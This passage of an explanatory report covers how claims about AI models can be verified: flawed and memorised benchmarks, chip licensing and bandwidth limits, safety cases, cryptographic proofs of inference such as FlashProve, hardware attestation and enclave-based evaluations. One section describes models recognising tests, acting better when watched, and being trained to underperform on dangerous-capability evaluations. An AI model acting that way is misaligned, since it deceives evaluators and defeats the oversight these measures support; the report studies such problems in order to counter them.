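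That screening missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests looks for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair with any other name fails. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

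The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of problems or their official solutions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

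OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The best models' pass rate had still climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if a model had passed every sound task, between 8 and 14 points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Another audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found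 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Even the lowest of these estimates is too high for a test that might decide whether a company may release a model.

A limit on capability can be verified only as well as the capability can be measured. Suppose an agreement bans models that can complete more than 60% of a set of tasks, but the tests wrongly reject every solution to 30% of those tasks. A model that can complete 80% of them would score about 56% and appear to comply, even if a verifier had established beyond doubt that the right model took the test under the agreed conditions and that the developer reported every run.

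Evaluators in turn depend on verification. To interpret a high score, they need to know whether the model trained on the answers, and usually only the developer has the records that would show this. OpenAI could find memorised solutions by questioning the models, but a model that fails to recite an answer may still have trained on it.

Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In its written reasoning on one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 noted that "hidden tests will check new behavior". That was harmless, but a model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would with ordinary users. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe making evaluations robust to such training as a very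 difficult open problem. A verifier might instead search the training records for signs of such training, but they think this would be hard without exposing the developer's secrets. Keeping the questions secret would only partly help, because a model may still recognise the style of a test. MIRI judges that, as of 2026, models' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

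### Is evaluation a form of verification?

An engineer could fairly object to separating testing from verification. In engineering, testing is one of the ordinary ways to verify that a product meets its requirements. If the requirement is a score of 15 or less, running the test verifies whether the model meets it. This usage is legitimate, and it is all a company needs when checking its own work.

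The meaning of "verify" matters when someone else has to rely on the result. If a law requires a company to "verify" that its model is below the limit, then in the engineering sense the company complies by running the test and filing the score. In the governance sense, it must also give the regulator evidence of which weights it tested, under what conditions, and how many runs it left out. Two states could sign a treaty that requires verification and discover later that one expected a certificate and the other expected inspections. Drafters can avoid this problem by listing the evidence each party must supply and who may examine it.

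### Chips that enforce rules

Designing a system to have a property is likewise different from showing other people that the system has it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out these two separate goals for large-scale computing, which should be governable, so that authorities can control access to it, and verifiable, so that outsiders can trust claims about its use. A chip might block forbidden work without letting outsiders confirm this, or it might report every job accurately and block none.

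**Offline licensing** makes a chip work only while it holds a valid licence. The licence has to expire because a regulator can't rely on sending an "off" signal to a chip whose owner may have disconnected it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips through a firmware update. The regulator issues a small signed file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used. It then counts down the cycles as the chip works and halts the chip when they run out. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles a second.

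Licensing makes stolen and smuggled chips nearly useless once their licences run out. But a licensed chip can be used for a forbidden training run as well as for a customer service chatbot, and licensing does not reveal which. The regulator still has to check that each chip runs the licensing firmware and cannot return to an older version, that owners are not saving up licences, and that no chips are missing. Petrie suggests checking the firmware and the use of licences through signed reports from the chips, and finding missing chips through random inspections. Rival states would also worry that the other side's regulator might secretly license a forbidden run. Petrie and colleagues point out that it is easy to show that a licence was issued but harder to show that none was. They suggest that chips could require signatures from several governments, which would make secret licensing much harder.

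An attacker with physical access might bypass the firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small licence checkers into the chip itself, each controlling an operation that the chip needs. Ten thousand checkers, at 40,000 transistors each, would add only about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. This strengthens enforcement but gives outsiders more to examine. They have to study the layout to confirm that no useful calculation can bypass the checkers, then take apart a sample of finished chips to confirm that the factory followed the layout.

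**Bandwidth limits** are aimed at training. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas a group of chips serving users needs to exchange little more than text with the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. If several such groups trained copies of a model with a trillion weights, and each weight's update took two bytes, one full exchange would be two terabytes. At one gigabyte a second, a limit from one proposal reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), that exchange would take about 33 minutes. A training method that needs an exchange every few seconds would be far too slow.

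The limit does not stop a group from training a smaller model on its own, and it does not show what the group is doing. Inspectors have to count the chips in each group, look for extra cables and confirm that the limit stays in force. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could help show which chips are working together.

The weakest point of the idea is that the verifier also has to know whether the limit is still low enough. If a training method needs only one exchange a day, a delay of 33 minutes hardly matters. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. He found no published calculation of a limit that would stop frontier training while leaving other scientific computing usable. Scher and Thiergart still consider limits on groups of chips one of the more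 promising options, because inspectors could enforce them with small changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. Ansari rates limits on cluster size as feasible in the near term if they are imposed from outside the chips, but as speculative if they are imposed inside them.

**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees**, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal by Petrie and colleagues to seal each AI chip, or a small group of them, inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. For each piece of work, it produces a signed record of the inputs, the outputs and the amount of computation. Other guarantee processors can add up the computation in these records. For example, records of 2, 3 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP on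 three groups of chips would give a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer could then show the verifier only a signed statement that the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

A FlexHEG that only issues receipts does not prevent anything, but governments could also have the firmware enforce rules, for instance by blocking further training when a model exceeds an agreed score on a test of dangerous abilities. A binding commitment is an option between these two. The owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and cannot cancel it, and other parties can confirm that the rule is in force.

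Some violations would not show up in the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws, which looks the same whether the person running it wants to repair or exploit them. A developer might also train several models, each below the compute limit, and combine them into one system that exceeds it. Outsiders would therefore need other information about how people use the results. They would also have to confirm that nobody has opened the enclosures, that the factory built the published design, and that the developer has no ordinary chips elsewhere.

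### Designing for verifiability

The people who have to trust a FlexHEG did not build it, and some may regard its builders as enemies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 design goals, several of which are for these people's benefit. For example, the device should contain no hidden means of surveillance or control, and third parties should be able to confirm that it works as described. Designing for verifiability means making choices like these early, so that outsiders can check the finished product without relying on the manufacturer's word.

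Making the device easy to audit sometimes conflicts with making it hard to attack. If engineers spread the security circuits throughout the AI chip, attackers will struggle to disable them, but so will auditors trying to examine them, especially since manufacturers keep most of the design secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in its own section of the chip, so that the manufacturer can publish the design of that section.

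How strong the enclosure must be also depends on what the device is for. If the device is meant to verify what a developer did last year, opening the enclosure only has to leave traces, because these would expose a developer who wants to cheat in secret. A device meant to secure a promise about next year has to disable the chip before an attacker gets control of it, because a state that has decided to abandon the agreement openly will not care about broken seals. Ansari argues that regimes should aim for reliable traces of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, and not for hardware that nobody can ever break into.

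Current AI chips may not meet either standard. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers appear to design most of them without important precautions, such as inviting leading outside experts to attack them, and that competition rewards speed over security. They also point out that chips locked to a set of rules offer assurance only after the verifier has found the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters without the lock.

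Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they roughly estimate that new chips with FlexHEGs built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those older chips at the frontier, counting from when manufacturers start work. That includes one to four years to change the designs. Adding components to existing servers would be quicker, although the added components might be easier for an attacker to detach.

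The history of the FlexHEG proposal is evidence that enforcement cannot replace verification. In the original version, the devices would have enforced agreed rules so reliably that no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was unrealistic, at least for early versions. Many safety rules are too vague for a chip to check, and nobody could justify trusting new hardware to be flawless. Early devices would probably need occasional inspections, which require a register of their owners and locations.

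### Safety cases

A safety case sets out evidence and argument that a particular use of a system is safe, drawing on evaluation, design and verification. For example, a developer might argue that customers could not use its model to make a nerve agent. The argument could rest on the model's poor score on a chemistry test, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and hardware that lets the model run only with the filter in place. Evaluators would have to measure the model's knowledge and how often the filter fails, engineers to build the filter and the hardware, and a verifier to establish that the tested model and filter are always the ones serving customers.

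If the verification is missing, good results elsewhere may count for little. Say the filter misses 1% of dangerous requests in tests, but the company switches it off for a tenth of its traffic to save money. The true share of dangerous requests that get through is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%,

or about eleven times what the safety case claims. Improving the filter until it missed nothing would only bring this down to 10%. On the other hand, a verifier who confirmed that the filter was always on would learn little if the 1% came from a test as poor as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI itself warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

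A safety case can also contain only true factual statements and still reach a false conclusion because its reasoning is flawed. For example, it might overlook that a customer could get the recipe by asking for it in harmless-looking pieces. Scher and Thiergart would like international agreements to depend on approved safety cases, but they think AI safety is not yet understood well enough for this. They therefore focus on simpler rules, such as a limit on training compute, which is a cruder guide to danger but one that a verifier can measure.

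## Cryptographic proof that a stated computation was run

A developer could show that it serves the same model it tested by giving a verifier the weights to repeat the calculation behind each reply. Few companies would agree to this, because anyone who holds the weights can copy the model. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by proving cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "the weights behind this commitment, given this prompt, produce this reply".

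Each cryptographic proof covers a single calculation, so a provider needs a new one for every reply. A theorem checked in Lean, by contrast, can hold for every input to a program. Until recently, producing a cryptographic proof took too much computation for the method to be practical for large models.

### How a provider proves a reply

The provider first commits to the weights by building a Merkle tree. It divides the data into blocks, hashes each block, and repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string is left, which it publishes. It can later disclose one block and the few hashes that connect it to the published string, and the verifier can confirm that the block was part of the committed data. If the provider hashed the whole file at once, it would have to disclose the whole file for every check. The provider also mixes random numbers into the data so that the disclosed blocks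 reveal nothing about the weights.

The provider then runs the model and records the intermediate results, known as the trace, which can be very large. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai. For a text of 16,384 tokens passing through a model with 32 billion weights, the trace contains about 600 billion numbers.

Next, software turns the arithmetic into constraints, which are equations that the numbers in the trace satisfy only if every step was correct. Checking a result is often easier than calculating it. *Measuring SNARK performance*, an explainer from the investment firm a16z crypto, gives the example of division. To divide x by y, the prover supplies the quotient q and the remainder r, and the constraint is x = qy + r. For 17 ÷ 5, the prover supplies 3 and 2, and 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. A second constraint has to keep the remainder between 0 and 4, because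 otherwise the prover could supply 2 and 7, which also satisfy the equation.

The arithmetic creates a similar loophole. These systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so two numbers that differ by that prime count as equal. If the prime were 13, a prover could pass off 20 as 7. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and sums inside a language model can approach that size. Solberg therefore attaches limits to every constraint so that neither side of an equation can reach the prime.

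The verifier cannot look at hundreds of billions of equations one by one, but a random check can cover a great many at once. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, A and B, gives the table C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr.

For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. If any entry of C is wrong, the probability that the check passes is at most one divided by the prime. In this simple version, the verifier has to hold all three tables. Modern systems avoid that by treating each long list of numbers as a polynomial, which the prover commits to and then evaluates only at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if there are 2^124 points to choose from, as in Sable, the check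 will almost certainly detect a false polynomial.

All this fails if the provider knows the random numbers before it commits to the trace, because it could then invent a trace that passes. The verifier could send the numbers afterwards, but the two would then have to exchange messages for every proof. Instead, the provider computes the numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so altering the trace changes them too. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a SNARK, or a zkSNARK if it also keeps the prover's data secret.

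The client takes the published commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, recomputes the random numbers, and tests the equations and the revealed blocks against the commitment. It accepts the proof only if everything matches.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers want such a system to have three properties. It is complete if an honest prover's proof of a true statement always passes. It is sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true.

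Solberg calculates that Sable has a soundness error of 2^-103, or about one in 10^31, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Sable is not zero-knowledge, so each proof leaks a little information about the numbers in the trace. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

A proof system that lacks cryptographic completeness will sometimes reject an honest provider. This property is unrelated to whether a provider's declarations are complete, since a provider could use a perfectly complete proof system for every reply it sends and still hide half its data centres.

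### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a different model to save money, or whether an attacker has tampered with the reply. Anthropic also hopes proofs of inference could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

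The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that anyone can download and that has about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion weights. The prover has to prove only the arithmetic that took place, so its work depends on those 17 billion weights rather than all 400 billion.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat it. One H100 chip can then prove about 111 tokens a second if it handles 24 requests together, with each batch taking nearly four minutes. If it handles one request at a time, it proves 17 tokens a second, so the largest request it accepts, 1,024 tokens, takes about a minute. The proof for a request of that size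 is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the same model with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The comparison is with processing a prompt, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Models use less chip time to read a prompt than to write a reply of the same length, so the overhead relative to a complete chat is probably smaller.

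At that price no provider would prove every reply, but it may not need to. If a verifier picks one request in 1,000, the extra cost is about 7%. Suppose the provider secretly sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model. A verifier who demands proofs for 300 random replies will include at least one of those with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

For this to work, the provider must have fixed all its replies before it learns which ones the verifier wants.

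The figure of 111 tokens a second counts every token the prover processes, including the prompt. Solberg notes that by default a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the one the model ranks highest after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Ticong reports that using this setting made no measurable difference to speed. FlashProve does not check the random sampling of words or detect whether somebody has cut a reply short.

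### What the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve depends on formal verification as well as cryptography. The team proved in Lean that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. There is also a fast C++ verifier for everyday use. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will.

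Help Net Security describes three versions of the system: the one in the paper, the one in Lean and the code that runs. Anthropic does not promise that all three match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper's claims, and the repository includes an interactive tool to help. The prover has not been formally verified. A fault in the prover could not make a sound verifier accept a false statement, because the verifier does not depend on the prover working correctly, but it could make proofs of true statements fail or reveal the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that an observer might learn something about the weights by timing each proof, a related risk that Anthropic did not address in this version.

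### Why ordinary replies do not match

AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Solberg points out that the order varies with the software and with how many requests the chip is processing together. The differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of its output from different text.

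A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules, and their proofs apply to that version. FlashProve's integer model chose a different top token from the usual 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if positions are treated as independent, the probability that a 100-token reply would match throughout is 0.932^100, or less than one in a thousand. Consistent with this, Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice throughout. A verifier who took a mismatch as evidence of fraud would routinely accuse honest providers.

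A looser rule could avoid this problem by accepting a reply if its tokens score close enough to the integer model's highest-scoring tokens, but the proof would lose much of its value. Ticong notes that passing such a test does not establish how the text was generated, and a smaller model trained to imitate the large one might often pass.

The provider could also serve the integer model to everyone. Solberg measured the resulting loss in quality. For one model, Sable's integer version agreed with the original's first choice of token at 86.3% of positions and was somewhat worse at predicting text. For two newer models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Many customers would probably accept this. But a regulator would have to make sure that evaluators had tested the integer version, because the proofs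 identify that version.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove ordinary floating-point replies, including random sampling, by specifying how much each operation may round. Song reports no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks on five models, which is evidence that honest replies pass. Independent researchers have not yet settled how far a dishonest provider could steer a reply by choosing every rounding error in its own favour, which a regulator would also want to know.

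### How fast the cost has fallen

The speeds in the table come from each system's developers, who used different models and hardware, so the figures are a better guide to the trend than to how the systems rank. The figures for zkLLM, zkGPT and Sable are from Solberg, and those for VerInf and Attestable are from Infobae.

| System | Published | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | Up to 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per inference |
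| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | About 22 seconds, without an AI chip |
| VerInf | Before FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Not Maverick | 53–77 tokens a second |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens a second |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |

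On the same model, FlashProve is about 900 times faster than VerInf when proving one request at a time and almost 6,000 times faster in batches, although better hardware may explain some of the difference. Attestable's numbers warrant more caution because the company has not published its code and, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out, labels the numbers alpha results.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to process it, and proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Its proofs cover whole replies, including random sampling and the decision to stop, and it handles texts 16 times as long as FlashProve can. However, its proof for 4,096 tokens is about seven times the size of FlashProve's and does not keep the weights secret. A verifier willing to trust a chipmaker can get similar assurance much more cheaply from confidential computing, and one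 allowed to hold the weights can rerun some of the requests.

### Tying a test score to a model

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to test results. The developer commits to its model's weights, runs the model on a set of questions, generates a proof that those weights produced each output, and publishes the proofs together. Anyone can then confirm that the committed model earned the stated score without repeating the test or seeing the weights.

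This would solve part of the problem with the company that announced 14 correct answers out of 100. At FlashProve's speed, proving 100 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take one chip about 15 minutes. The company could not run the test ten times and report the lowest score, because a model that always picks its highest-ranked token gives the same answers every time. It could test ten slightly different models and submit the one that scored lowest. But it would then have to serve that model to customers, because proofs for replies from any other weights would fail against the commitment used in the test. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, and adds that developers have their own reason to want it, as a defence against insiders who might tamper with a model.

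The client needs to get the commitment from someone other than the provider. Ticong stresses this because a provider could otherwise commit to a cheap model, give it the expensive model's name, and produce valid proofs indefinitely. An evaluator would solve this problem by publishing the commitment alongside the test results.

These proofs do not show whether the model is safe. A provider can prove that a reply came from the stated model even if the reply gives working instructions for a nerve agent. Proving a benchmark score also would not make up for flaws in the benchmark, such as those in SWE-bench Verified.

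### Proving a training run

The company that claims to have run no training above 10^26 FLOP would need proofs about training, which are much less advanced. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, which proves that a network resulted from training on committed data. The proof is under two megabytes however long the training lasts, and takes a fraction of a second to check. For an image classifier with 10 million weights that saw 16 images at a time, producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger than that classifier.

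Published measurements all cover computations far smaller than a frontier training run, so the overhead at that scale is a guess. If researchers brought it down to the 72 times that FlashProve needs for inference, proving the 69 million chip-hours of a run at the limit would take about 5 billion chip-hours, or 19 years on 30,000 chips. Training is also harder to prove than inference, because the weights change at every step and the developer would have to train in exact arithmetic from the start.

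If proofs took far less computation to produce, they could establish that a declared run was carried out correctly. The company declared 6 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest run. It could prove that it produced the finished model by training a trillion weights, starting from random values, on 10 trillion tokens of text, and the total FLOP follows from those two numbers. The proof has to include the random start because otherwise the company could begin from weights it had already trained for months and prove only the last part of the training.

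No such proof can verify the company's claim that it ran nothing else. The company chooses which computations to prove, and those proofs remain valid even if it also carries out a secret training run. Reducing the soundness error does not help, because every statement the company proved may be true.

Razzaq reports that Anthropic suggests regulators could use proofs indirectly, to confirm that hardware is serving users and so is not free to train. With 100,000 chips, the verifier needed to account for about 96% of the year's chip-hours. Proofs could establish that the company produced the billions of replies it declared, and the model's size gives the minimum arithmetic those replies required. But a proof does not record which chip did the work or how long it took. If half the chips were enough to write all the replies, the company could have trained on the other half and would have the same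 proofs. The verifier would still need to know what each chip was doing and when.

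## Signed reports from hardware: what is running, and where

Attestation shows which machine produced a reply, which a cryptographic proof of the reply does not. It uses a report signed by a key that exists only inside one chip. The report shows what software the machine had loaded when the verifier asked, and producing it takes almost no computation. But the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and several other parties.

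### How a machine reports on its own software

Suppose a company claims that a server runs only an agreed program for answering users, and a regulator wants to check this from its own office. The check has six steps:

1. **Key.** During manufacture, the maker places a secret key in the chip. The circuits can sign messages with the key but never output it. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
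2. **Measurement.** As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip combines each hash with the value already in a special register: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer). Software cannot set this register directly, so a program that loads later cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.
3. **Challenge.** The regulator sends a random number that it has never used before.
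4. **Report.** The chip signs the register's value together with the random number. A report saved from last week would contain the wrong number.
5. **Certificates.** The regulator checks the signature against the chip's certificate, and the certificate against a master key that the maker has published.
6. **Comparison.** The regulator builds the agreed program from its published source code, calculates the value that the register should contain, and compares the two.

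The last step works only if the same source code always builds into exactly the same file, which programmers have to arrange deliberately. The weights need separate treatment because a server usually loads them after it has started. The agreed program can hash the weights and have the chip include the result in the report.

Each report describes one moment, so the regulator has to keep asking. If the company secretly loads training software for a tenth of the time, and the regulator sends 30 challenges at random moments, the probability that at least one arrives during the forbidden work is

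1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

The regulator must require a reply in less time than the server takes to restart, or the company could reload the agreed program before answering. It must also treat a missing reply as a failed check. Otherwise a company with 100,000 chips could leave out 10,000 of them, perhaps by claiming they were broken, and use those for the forbidden run in the earlier example.

### Confidential computing and whom it leaves the verifier to trust

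Confidential computing adds secrecy to attestation. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area, called an enclave, so that even the server's administrators cannot read it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) explains that early enclaves protected a single program and had little memory, whereas newer ones from AMD, Intel and Amazon protect a whole virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software).

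Nvidia brought signed reports to AI chips with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept them in the next generation, Blackwell. An enclave on the server's main processor holds the program and exchanges encrypted data with the AI chip. The chip signs a report covering its own identity, firmware and settings, and the main processor signs a separate report covering the program. A regulator who checked only the chip's report would learn that the chip was genuine and unaltered, but not whether it was training a model or answering users.

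Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, point out that users of such an enclave need not trust the cloud provider or the holder of the cloud account. They still have to trust:

- **The makers of both processors,** who could certify a fake chip or build in a hidden weakness.
- **The operator of the attestation service,** which checks the signatures and compares the measurements with approved values. Nvidia and Microsoft run such services. Anyone else could run one, but users would then have to trust that operator.
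- **The people who wrote and reviewed the code,** because a measurement identifies a program without showing that it is free of flaws.
- **Whoever has physical possession of the machine,** a problem that becomes acute between rival states.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the computation on hardware from several makers, to reduce dependence on any single one. They note that each party can then choose which report to believe, but that a single broken enclave is enough to leak everybody's secrets.

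### Testing a model that the tester cannot see

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In a real evaluation, Anthropic would want to protect its model and the institute its test questions. For the trial, Anthropic instead supplied a small public model, GPT-2, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions.

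Each side kept its file on its own servers and published a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions. Both organisations then reviewed the code, checked the attestation of an enclave with an H100 chip on Microsoft's cloud, and signed their approval. The real files were sent, encrypted, to the enclave only after both had signed, and the model processed the questions there. The results went to the researcher who had proposed the test, and the enclave shut down and erased the remaining data.

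Neither side had to hand its file to the other, but the researcher saw the model's full architecture. This was harmless because the model was public, but a developer would normally want to hide the architecture. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

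Harack argues that this approach could be applied at scale today. The trial is weak evidence for that, because GPT-2 fits easily on one chip, whereas the largest models are spread over many. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about a model, and list this as a problem for further research.

A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its proprietary models inside an enclave. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller ones, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested it with unpublished questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety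 Institute used its own questions. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers. However, the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on the hardware protections to keep their questions secret from the company that held the machines.

Schnabl and colleagues also connect the test to the product that people use. In their design, an auditor sends encrypted questions and a developer sends encrypted weights to a new enclave, which runs the test and signs a report linking the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. The report goes into a public log. An enclave that serves users loads a model only if the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log, and each user can receive a signed record connecting the reply to the audited model.

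This would resolve most doubts about the company that announced 14 correct answers out of 100. The report identifies the model, and the company could not secretly repeat the test until it got a low score, because the auditor has to send the questions to every new enclave.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no AI chips, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on an AI chip.

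| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores at the same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, Nvidia L40S chip | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues also give an overhead of 21.7 times relative to the AI chip, but that figure is for an ordinary processor *without* an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip, not far below the 72 times that FlashProve needed for a cryptographic proof.

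Most of that overhead comes from doing AI arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with AI chips that support confidential computing. Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss of less than 5% for the H100's enclave alone. Neither group measured its figure, but even the higher one would be far below the overhead of a cryptographic proof.

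### Private inference in commercial use

Companies have begun to sell the same protection to ordinary customers as "private inference". The customer's software checks the server's report, then encrypts the prompt so that only the code inside the enclave can read it. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that providers use this as evidence that they keep no copies of their customers' data. A customer can compare the report with published code instead of relying on a privacy policy. If the report includes the fingerprint of the weights, a regulator can also use it to check which model the public is using.

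Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice made private inference a selling point. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers about the method by November 2026, when OpenAI said that it was testing it.

In the same month, a security researcher tested for leaks by planting fake secrets in prompts and watching for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of those providers. One was apparently Phala, which had been receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a development mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the enclave worked as designed, but attackers exploited flaws in the software running inside it.

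One outside company had reviewed every NEAR AI release since July and noticed part of the weakness, but missed the steps that the attackers used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, did not find a different weakness in Venice's encryption. No professional firm had examined this software, apart from a 2025 audit of a component that several providers share.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

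A chip that can sign a fresh challenge can also help to show where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the challenge and measures the time t until the signed reply arrives. The signal had to travel to the chip and back, so if its speed is v, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ v × t/2.

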